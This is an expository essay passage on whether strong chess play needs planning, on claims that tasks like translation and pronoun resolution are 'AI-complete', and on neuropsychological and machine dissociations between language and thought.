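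Masters recognise good moves, but they also plan. De Groot had used a single, fairly simple position. When other researchers used harder ones, the better players did search deeper, and Campitelli and colleagues cite one study in which a grandmaster could look 40 half-moves ahead. Gobet and Simon later combined recognition and search in one account, in which a player imagines a move, recognises the kind of position it leads to, thinks of a typical reply, and so on. The player uses recognition to pick out the few lines worth following, because there are far too many to follow them all in one's head.

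Strong human players can plan, and do so when the position calls for it. Players of similar strength may still differ a good deal in how well they calculate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, gave a set of chess puzzles to five rated players. A player rated 2035 solved 75% of them, the same share as one rated 2400, while a player rated 2265 solved half. The sample was very small, though, and at least one of the ratings came from an online site.

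### Chess networks without search

Researchers can come close to switching off a chess program's ability to look ahead and then see how well it plays, which they can't do with a grandmaster. Like AlphaGo, DeepMind's self-taught chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position it is given, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win, and the search uses these to decide which continuations to explore. Without the search, the program plays the move that the network rates highest.

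The network can still play very well because it is trained on the results of searches. If a search shows that a natural-looking capture loses a piece four moves later, training adjusts the network to give that capture a low score without searching. After enough examples, one pass through the network gives roughly the answer a long search would, including in positions not in the training data.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chess engine Stockfish to score the possible moves in positions from ten million games, then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. Their program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in such games, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar,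 Cheng and Chen, 2026).

That result is a clear counterexample to the claim that strong play requires explicit search during a game, but not yet to the claim that it requires planning. Stockfish did a great deal of planning to produce the training data, and Ruoss's group called its method "amortized planning", which suggests that the planning was done in advance. The network might also be looking ahead internally, even though nobody designed it to.

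Erik Jenner and colleagues tested for planning in 2024 in the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them over a series of layers. Jenner's group took positions in which the network had found a single best line: its own move, the opponent's reply, and its second move. They replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position and measured how much this affected the move the network chose. The effect was small for most squares but unusually large for the square where the network's second move would land. They also trained a simple program to predict that second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

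The simple program's success in reading off the later move shows that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it. The replacement experiment shows that the choice of the present move depends on it. So at least some of the time, this network picks its move partly by representing what will happen afterwards, which can fairly be called looking ahead.

But Jenner's group chose sharp positions, in which the right move depends on what follows, so their result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in quiet positions, where general knowledge of good squares and weak pawns may be enough. The look-ahead they found is also far shorter than a grandmaster's 40 half-moves. A network has a fixed number of layers (Bhaskar and colleagues used a version with 15), so unlike a search, it can't keep following a line for as long as the position requires.

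Despite these results, someone who thinks strong play requires planning can still say that it requires either look-ahead at the board or the stored results of earlier look-ahead. That is probably true of every strong player so far. A grandmaster who plays twenty opening moves from memory is also relying on analysis that somebody did earlier. But because the claim allows either possibility, refuting it would require finding a strong player who doesn't look ahead and never learned from anyone who did.

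### Language models at the board

Language models learned chess mostly from written games and books. Many can now also write out a long series of reasoning steps before answering, which gives them a way to plan explicitly. Their chess play might therefore show whether a system that can plan in other tasks can also plan at chess.

Until recently, language models were very bad at chess. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, set them against an opponent that picks legal moves at random, and most could not beat it consistently. Models that reasoned before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its low setting, then played a chess engine and earned a rating of 758, slightly above the average for players on a popular chess website.

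Many of the failures had little to do with chess. A model had to choose among three commands (show the board, list the legal moves, make a move), and it lost the game if it kept giving invalid ones. Models without reasoning lost 72% of their games that way. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves in the prompt and left only the move command, the score of one small reasoning model rose from 73% to 97%. A poor result in such a test is weak evidence that a model can't plan, because the model may have failed at something else.

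In 2026 *ChessArena* (2026) still reported that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs. The newest models can. An online table, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives Maia-1100 a fixed rating of 1628 and a random player 400, and rates language models on the same scale:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
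| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, November 2026) | medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (OpenAI, 2023) | none | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | high | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
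| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | high | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | none | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

These numbers are rough. Several are based on only a handful of games, and ratings from different tests can be far apart. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points higher. Still, the best language models now play about as well as a strong club player, and they rarely break the rules. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, which means about an 18% chance of at least one illegal attempt over a game of 40 moves.

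Some models play much better with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, is rated 328 at its minimal reasoning setting, 649 at low and 1866 at medium. The settings change only how much the model writes before it moves. This fits the idea that the model is planning in writing, though some of the gain may come from keeping track of where the pieces are. More reasoning does not always help, however. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at its low setting and 501 at its highest.

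The strangest entry is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no written reasoning yet plays as well as Maia-1100 and rates over a thousand points above GPT-5.5. GPT-4 came out the same year and was better for most purposes, but it rates below a player that moves at random. So a language model can play decent amateur chess without planning in writing, and being good at other kinds of reasoning doesn't guarantee that level of play. A rating doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct looks ahead internally, as Leela's network sometimes does.

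### Unfamiliar positions

As positions become less familiar, a model that relies on remembered games should get worse faster than one that works out the consequences of moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this with 1,500 positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. A third of the positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the rest, the researchers put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, much as Chase and Simon had done in their experiments with people.

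With as little reasoning as the settings allowed, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves, and 51.6% of those with scattered pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Both sets of figures include answers that the scoring program could not read, which were common for Claude. Pleiss and colleagues rightly regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. A bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, so a system that had learned the rules shouldn't break them more often in unfamiliar positions. A system that can't tell which moves are legal in those positions can't plan reliably there, so its good moves in the familiar positions must have come mostly from something other than planning.

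The quality of the legal moves fell too. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter of a pawn per legal move compared with the engine's choice, while random legal moves lost about four times as much. On boards with scattered pieces, its legal moves were no better than random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues then gave GPT-5 more room to reason. With each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% on the scattered boards, where it also wrote about five times as much. The 65% is a drop from more than eight pawns per move to three, in positions where memory should be of very little use, so their suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers seems too strong. Scattered boards are also harder to play. The average loss of the chess engine Leela, which hardly relies on remembered games in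 such positions, ranged from 0.04 to 0.54 of a pawn across the three kinds of position. A simpler reading is that written reasoning lets the model work things out in unfamiliar positions, but not well. The study didn't compare the model with people, so we don't know how much worse people would play on the same boards.

### A chess network inside a language model

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton described Queen, a language model with Leela's network built into it. Queen writes an analysis of a position, then gives its move and the moves it expects to follow. It has about four billion parameters, which is very small for a language model. In 32 games against eight engine opponents, it earned a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster and well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201.

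The group first trained the connection between the two networks with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, now or after a given series of moves. It then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Queen's rating was then 1782, and seven rounds of further training added the remaining 915 points. In each round, Queen proposed three moves in a position and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and if Stockfish judged the new line better than Queen's old one, the explanation became training material. Queen thus learned to write immediately what it had previously found only by looking one move further ahead, using the same method that gives chess networks their strength.

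Bhaskar and colleagues tested what Leela's network contributed by replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. This version was rated 514, the score their method gives to a model that lost all 32 games. They also got 514 when they kept the chess network and left out the questions about the board. Both tests came before the seven rounds, so the results should be compared with the full system's rating of 1782 at that stage rather than its final 2697. Neither part was enough alone at that point, and without the later rounds we can't say how far either version would have improved.

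Queen's own analysis gives some idea of how much its good moves depend on looking ahead. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it expected to follow was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. In almost a third of the positions, it chose an acceptable move but was wrong about what should come next. The gap was about 25 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three may still have looked ahead to choose the first move, since the mistake might come late in the line. But a player can reconsider after every move, so a partly wrong plan can still be good enough to win.

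Queen also plays chess better than it explains it. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61, although Queen should take about 97% of the points in a match between the two. Sol may have favoured its own style, but it also scored Queen's explanations below those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model whose chess rating is 875 points lower.

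## Problems thought to need the whole of intelligence

The machines that mastered chess could do nothing else. At least a decade before Deep Blue's victory, AI researchers thought that some other problems, including translating between languages and understanding pictures, could be solved only by a system with general human-level intelligence. They called these problems "AI-complete". LessWrong's *AI-complete* credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who adapted it from "NP-complete", a term in the mathematical theory of computation. Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, where he wrote that a solution to any one AI problem would solve all the others.

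### The mathematical original

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other NP problem into it.

Suppose a host has a list of which of her 100 guests know each other, and she wants a program to find ten who all know each other. Another host, with a similar list, wants to find ten guests who are all strangers. She can use the first host's program if she swaps the entries in her list, so that acquaintances appear as strangers and strangers as acquaintances. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP converts into a certain problem in logic. Researchers have since proved that thousands of other problems, including both hosts' problems, are NP-complete, usually by converting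 a problem already known to be NP-complete into the new one. Because the conversions work with any method, a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

The prediction about chess lacked an argument of that kind, and the people who called problems AI-complete usually lacked one too. Nobody had a procedure for turning the task of recognising a face into a paragraph to translate. Roman Yampolskiy later formally defined a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be converted into it, but the definition does not provide the conversions. According to LessWrong, people mostly use the term to convey that a problem is hard in a special way. FOLDOC's *AI-complete* (1995), an entry in an online dictionary of computing, sums it up as "just too hard". Even that misreads the original term, "NP-complete". The proofs show that a fast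 method for solving any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for solving them all, but nobody has proved that the problems are hard.

### "The box was in the pen"

There was a serious argument for counting machine translation among these problems, and it is older than the term "AI-complete". It came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem who had worked on machine translation himself. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses a short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is very happy. Someone translating this into French has to decide whether the pen is a *stylo*, for writing, or a *parc*, for small children to play in. Any reader knows it is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that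 no "existing or imaginable program" could enable a computer to work this out.

Readers get it right because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, which the story doesn't mention. Bar-Hillel's colleagues tended to reply that someone could give the computer this information. He answered that other sentences would need other facts, so the computer would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he considered absurd. A list of facts wouldn't be enough either. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these things when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

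Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine could not match a qualified translator unless a person corrected its output, but he was not against using computers for translation. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), whose appendix contains this argument, has a heading that describes high-quality, partly mechanised translation as attainable in the near future. Bar-Hillel (1962) was firmer about full automation, which he thought would never come close to matching qualified translators, even on scientific texts. His critique persuaded others in the field. Oettinger (1963) agreed with its main outlines and thought it too well known to repeat.

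The premise that some sentences require knowledge of the world is sound. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for readers who already know a lot but fails without that knowledge. In his example, a program that associates inkstands with writing pens translates "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but gets "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because the nearby words are the same and it again takes "pen" to mean a writing pen.

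It is also reasonable to think that almost any fact might matter to some sentence. The weak premise is that no machine could have such knowledge. Bar-Hillel considered only facts that people would write down for the computer and rules of inference that they would devise. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text have since learned a great deal about the sizes of things without anyone listing them. Elsewhere he said only that full automation would not come in the "foreseeable future", and he was right for several decades.

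His conclusion also depends on requiring the program to get every sentence right. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. Suppose one sentence in 200 depends on a fact that the program lacks, and the program guesses between two meanings. It will get 99.75% of sentences right, which is good enough for many purposes. But a book of 5,000 sentences will contain 25 such sentences, and the program will get about 12 of them wrong. Its chance of getting all 25 right is about one in 33 million.

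Bar-Hillel thought that people underestimated how hard it would be to go from solving most of a problem to solving all of it, a mistake he called the "80% fallacy". A Russian sentence of twenty words might start with tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and a program might cut these to about 80. Even though the program has eliminated nearly all the renderings, four words could still have three possible meanings each (3^4 = 81), and those may be the words that require knowledge of the world to translate.

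### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test consisting entirely of difficult sentences. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in his doctoral thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the test's history. Two people who helped to build the test co-wrote the paper, Leora Morgenstern and the same Ernest Davis who reviewed *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

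The best-known question begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. In a second version of the sentence, "small" replaces "large" and the answer changes. A program that always picks the nearest noun gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets only one right. The test used one randomly chosen version from each pair, so such a program would score 50% on average.

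Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could answer from the meanings of single words, such as one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant. He excluded sentences that a program could answer from word associations too. If a sentence says that a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program could answer correctly just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

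With these methods ruled out, a program seemed to need to reason as people apparently do. A reader of the trophy sentence uses the fact that an object fits only into a container that is big enough. In another question, Bob has paid for Charlie's education but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to work out which of them is hurt or ungrateful. Levesque and his collaborators believed that a system able to reason with such knowledge would also know much else and could learn still more.

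Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, correctly warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would attract clever brute-force techniques that solved it without any understanding.

For a few years there was little sign of this. One reasoning program solved 84% of the questions when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, and fewer than half when it had to do this work itself. Then language models improved very quickly:

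| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only official contest | 58% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on 40,000 similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

The contest used 60 pronoun questions, mostly from books. The other scores are for a standard set of 273 questions, and people scored 92.1% on about half of that set.

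The simplest method was to write the sentence twice, once with "the trophy" in place of "it" and once with "the suitcase", and see which version the language model gave a higher probability. The largest gains came from training a model further on many questions of the same kind.

### Clues in the questions

Some of the questions were easier than their writers had intended. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose correctly without knowing anything about storms or houses. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found clues like this in 37 of the 273 questions.

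Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, set out to make a larger test without such clues. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, had other workers check them, and kept about 53,000 questions. To find clues that a person might miss, they used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, had them guess the answers to the other questions, and removed questions for which more than three quarters of the guesses were correct. They repeated this until few such questions were left.

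The filter caught patterns that a search for associated words would miss. In one pair of sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can match "exciting" with the balls he loves and "dull" with the blocks he ignores. After filtering, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94%.

That gap closed within about two years, when another model reached 91%. By then, Kocijan and colleagues had little confidence in the test. In one of the filtered questions, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program has to say who had terrible nerves. The wording of another question gives away the answer. The filter had also often removed one twin and kept the other, leaving more than half of the remaining questions without a twin. On those questions, it was no longer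 possible to catch a program giving the same answer to both twins.

In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored the twins together again, giving credit only when a model got both right. Scores fell by about 10 points on Levesque's test and 13 on WinoGrande. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that gets 90% of sentences right, with its errors scattered at random, would get both twins right only 81% of the time. A more damaging result came from removing the two candidates from the sentences, which should have made the questions unanswerable. A model still got both twins right in 40% of pairs on Levesque's test, compared with 25% by chance.

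Kocijan and colleagues conclude that working out what pronouns refer to does not require common sense. They also suggest that flaws in the test may explain part of the models' success. These points are in tension, because if the models succeeded only by using clues in the test, their success does not show that the task can be done without common sense.

The known clues can't fully explain the models' scores, though. A program that answered the 37 flawed questions correctly and guessed the rest would score about 57%. There may be subtler clues, and the questions had been on the web for years, so some models may have seen them in training. Still, the models of 2019 and 2020 probably had some real ability to resolve pronouns. They lacked much of what people mean by common sense, however. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick the correct explanation for it from a list. A person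 who knows that large things don't fit into small ones can also use this to pack a suitcase, but the scores were not evidence that the models could use such knowledge in other tasks.

Newer models are much better at these things, but if the models of 2019 really could resolve pronouns, they are still a counterexample to the original assumption.

### Karpathy's photograph

Pictures seemed to require even more knowledge than sentences. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, used a single photograph to argue that computers were very far from seeing as people do. It shows a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, standing behind him, presses a toe on the scale. Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out, including that the people are in a hallway, that three mirrors show some of them twice, and that one of them is Obama, who takes up only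 a small part of the image. The viewer also has to understand how scales work, what the man being weighed can't see, and why the people watching are amused.

This is Bar-Hillel's argument applied to a picture instead of a sentence. A list like this records how one person would explain the joke, and getting the joke may take less, even though each item seems necessary and it's easy to think of more. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reproduces the photograph's caption, which gives the location as a volleyball locker room. So Karpathy seems to have got the first item wrong and still found the picture funny.

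When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, one demonstration had the model explain a comic picture of a bulky old monitor cable plugged into a phone. Models that accept images can now explain Karpathy's photograph too, but it has become a poor test because his own explanation has been online since 2012 and a model may have been trained on it. Pictures that nobody has written about are better evidence, and current models can explain many of those.

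### Broad models and narrow translators

The photograph is the best evidence for AI-completeness. No program built only to explain jokes came before the general language models, as Deep Blue did in chess. The models that can explain such a picture can also translate, write computer programs and answer questions about law. Someone could therefore argue that the researchers of the 1980s were right, because narrow programs failed for decades to fully solve the problems on their list, and general language models were the first to do so.

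RoBERTa reached 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019 without broad abilities. The model had learned to fill in missing words in a huge and varied collection of text. After extra training, it could choose which of two candidates a pronoun referred to, but it could not hold a conversation or follow an instruction.

Translation is an even clearer case, because narrow systems were good at it years before capable chatbots existed. In 2016 Google Translate began to use neural networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about translation. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news stories. But Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon found that judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences.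 Still, these systems, which could only translate, handled most ordinary sentences well enough to be useful to millions of people.

Translation systems did much worse on the sentences that Bar-Hillel had worried about. In 2021, Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich tested systems with sentences based on WinoGrande, including one about a gardener who used the shovel more than the rake because "it" was poorly made. German uses a different pronoun for each tool, so the translator must know which one was poorly made. The systems did poorly on such sentences, and when they were wrong, they tended to use masculine forms. Other researchers found that translation systems often gave doctors and nurses the stereotypical gender, even when the sentence indicated otherwise.

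General language models have since overtaken most of these systems. The title of the 2024 report on the main annual comparison of translation systems said that the era of language models had arrived but translation was not solved, and the 2025 title called for an end to testing on easy material. But specialised systems have not disappeared. Tencent reported that a translation model with only seven billion parameters came first in 30 of the 31 language pairs it entered in 2025. Like RoBERTa, it began as a general language model and was then trained further for one task.

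In 2026, machine translation between widely used languages is usually fluent and accurate, but it is less reliable for languages with little written text to learn from. People still check translations when mistakes would be serious. A US health care rule issued in 2024, for example, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts, the arrangement Bar-Hillel recommended. No finite test could show that a machine gets every sentence right, and human translators make mistakes too. A fairer standard is to make no more mistakes than a qualified translator, including on the hard sentences. The best systems may already meet this standard for some languages and some kinds of text.

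The claim that good translation requires general intelligence is false if "good" means good on most sentences. It could still be true if "good" means good on every sentence, and we can sketch a way to turn other problems into translation, which claims of AI-completeness usually lacked. A question with two possible answers that any ordinary reader could settle, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large, can be put into a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In French, the trophy is masculine and the suitcase is feminine, so the pronoun in a French translation gives the answer. A system that never made a mistake in translation would therefore answer every question that can be put into this form, and such questions exist about almost any subject.

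Most facts are hard to fit into a natural pair of sentences, so Davis could write only about three Winograd schemas an hour. The conversion also covers only what a reader needs to know to understand a text. For example, a perfect translator would have to know which tool the gardener disliked, but would not need to be able to design a better rake.

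## Language, thought and understanding as separable abilities

The language model RoBERTa could work out what a pronoun referred to but could not hold a conversation. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, would call this a dissociation. They have long used such cases to decide which mental abilities are separate, but they still disagree about how much they can conclude from them. The disagreement matters for language models because people expect a model that writes well to think well, a model that has learned "A is B" to infer "B is A", and a model that can explain an idea to be able to apply it.

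### What a damaged brain can show

Suppose that after a stroke a patient can still name everyday objects but can no longer do long division. The reason may be that division is harder. If both tasks draw on the same mental resource, and naming needs 30% of its healthy level while division needs 70%, a patient left with 50% will still be able to name objects but not divide. The case therefore doesn't establish that the brain has separate parts for naming and division, and that the stroke damaged only the one for division.

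A double dissociation rules out this explanation. If another patient can do long division but can't name a spoon, one shared resource can't account for both patients, because anyone with enough of it for division would also have enough for naming. Two patients with a reading disorder called deep dyslexia are a real example. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate systems, or modules.

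The psychologist David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that damage to a single network can produce the same pair of patterns. He trained an artificial neural network to produce a word's meaning from its spelling, and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the extra features let the network make better use of its recurrent connections, which feed its activity back into it, when processing concrete words. For those words, it therefore depended less on the feed-forward connections that lead from spelling to meaning. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired performance on concrete words, although the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

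Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), found them in a network with only one mechanism and explained them as the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, a few will by chance become much worse at one task and a few others at the other. Neuropsychologists tend to write up patients with striking patterns, so their published cases could also come from the tails. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociations cannot, in general, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case needs judging on its merits.

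These objections are about whether two abilities use separate machinery. A single dissociation still shows that one ability doesn't require the other, even if it arose only because division is harder than naming. But a dissociation in an adult shows only what the adult needs now. The patient who can still name objects learned to name them with an undamaged brain, and may have used abilities that have since disappeared, like the scaffolding Minsky's builder takes down once the walls are up.

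### False dissociations in machines

A language model can seem to lack an ability because of the way researchers test for it. To find out whether a model knows that "The dogs is asleep" is ungrammatical, researchers commonly either ask it or check whether it gives a higher probability to "The dogs are asleep". *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the two methods in many languages. For the languages with the most text available, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, before any training to follow instructions, was 47 percentage points more accurate when tested by probabilities than by questions. For the largest, with 27 times as many parameters, the difference was only 7 points. Someone who had only asked questions would have concluded that the small model knew far less grammar than it did.

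Tests of factual knowledge show a similar effect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95% to 98% of the facts. But for roughly 30% of them, the two models failed at least one of four plain questions when answering without written reasoning. Whether they "know" a fact depends on whether knowing it means being able to complete the passage or being able to answer questions about it.

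The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability because it passed a test in a way the designers did not intend, such as by using clues in the wording of a Winograd schema. Multiple-choice tests have this problem too. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports a study of 11 models in which reordering the answers on a widely used benchmark affected performance, although the order shouldn't matter to someone who knows the answers.

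### Thought without language

Global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, leaves people able to understand and produce only a few words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and navigate complicated social situations. If thinking required language, they should be unable to do these things.

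In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three patients with severe aphasia who had lost the ability to use structure in sentences but could still use it in arithmetic. The patients could not reliably tell who was chasing whom in sentences like "The boy chased the girl", where only the order of the words shows it. Yet they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, and they could solve problems with brackets, where they had to work out which part to do first.

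Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that language and thought are separable. The areas that respond when people hear, read or produce sentences respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read a computer program or think about what someone else believes. In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combined the two kinds of evidence in *Nature* and argued that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than for thought. They added that some people with developmental disorders have fairly good language despite serious difficulties with reasoning, so good language does not guarantee good thinking either. They also argued that languages are well suited to communication, partly because common words tend to be short.

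Varley's patients had spoken for decades before their strokes, so they may have needed language to learn the abilities they kept. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found some evidence for this in Nicaragua, where deaf children began to develop a new sign language in the late 1970s. Adults who had learned an early form of it, with few signs for thinking or believing, did worse than younger signers on a test of whether they understood that other people can have false beliefs. Two years later the adults had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

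That suggests that language helps people learn to reason about beliefs, though the adults may also have improved because they were spending more time with other signers. It doesn't conflict with the evidence from aphasia, because a person might need words to learn to reason about beliefs but not to keep doing it. Tests for aphasic patients also have to use little language, so they leave out many kinds of thinking. For example, a lawyer with global aphasia couldn't read a contract, so it would be hard to find out whether she could still reason about one.

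### Language without thought

The patients show that several kinds of thought do not require language. Whether language requires thought was hard to test until recently, because anyone who spoke fluently could also think. Mahowald and colleagues describe two common mistakes about language models: assuming that a system good at language must be good at thinking, and assuming that a system bad at thinking must be a poor model of language. These are logically the same claim, that language requires thought, and a system with good language but poor thinking would refute it.

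Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language ability. "Formal linguistic competence" is getting the form of a language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or knowing that "a beautiful five days" is acceptable English although "a days" is not. "Functional linguistic competence" is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, tracking a situation and understanding other people.

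Mahowald and colleagues date the arrival of formal competence to models about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. Asked to continue a sentence about the meaning of life, GPT-2 wrote that "people are just machines" and that "everything about being with people" is tied to certain characteristics. The passage is grammatical, but it is hard to say what it means. By 2024, they judged that models' formal competence in English was close to human level, while their functional competence was still patchy. Formal competence had improved greatly with more training text, but functional competence had improved less consistently, and developers were increasingly relying on further training for particular behaviours or on connecting the model to other software.

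Models have since become much better at mathematics and other reasoning, mainly through this sort of further training, so the gap between language and reasoning ability is considerably smaller in the newest ones. GPT-2 is still a counterexample to the claim that language requires thought, because it could write grammatical English but could not reason through a simple word problem.

A defender of the claim could still say that GPT-2's command of form was shallower than it looked. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) provides some support for this. Wilson and Frank taught people and models a made-up verb in sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___". Only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked. No real English verb seems to have this restriction, so the verb was very hard to connect with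 any familiar meaning. People learned which nouns went where and were about as accurate in the passive ("has always been blorked by"), although they had never seen the verb used that way. The models, which included GPT-2 and a version of Meta's Llama, were clearly less accurate in the passive. The models succeeded only when people did the blorking and drinks were blorked, which let them treat the verb as something like "drink".

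Most English speakers can tell that if you can blork something, it can be blorked, so the models' failure to infer this is a real gap in formal competence. However, the largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The models also had to learn the verb through changes to their weights, and a model may fail to generalise from something it learned that way even when it could easily generalise from an example in its prompt.

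### Systematicity and the reversal curse

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that being able to think some thoughts requires being able to think certain related ones. In their example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and vice versa. They called this property systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind.

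*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains why a mind that can think that John loves Mary should also be able to think that Mary loves John. If the mind represents the first thought as a formula, loves(John, Mary), it must have symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a way of putting them in order, which is all it needs for loves(Mary, John). A neural network might store each thought as a pattern of activity without separable parts, so nothing about the design guarantees that a network with one thought will have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to behave systematically, but they objected that being a network would not explain why it did.

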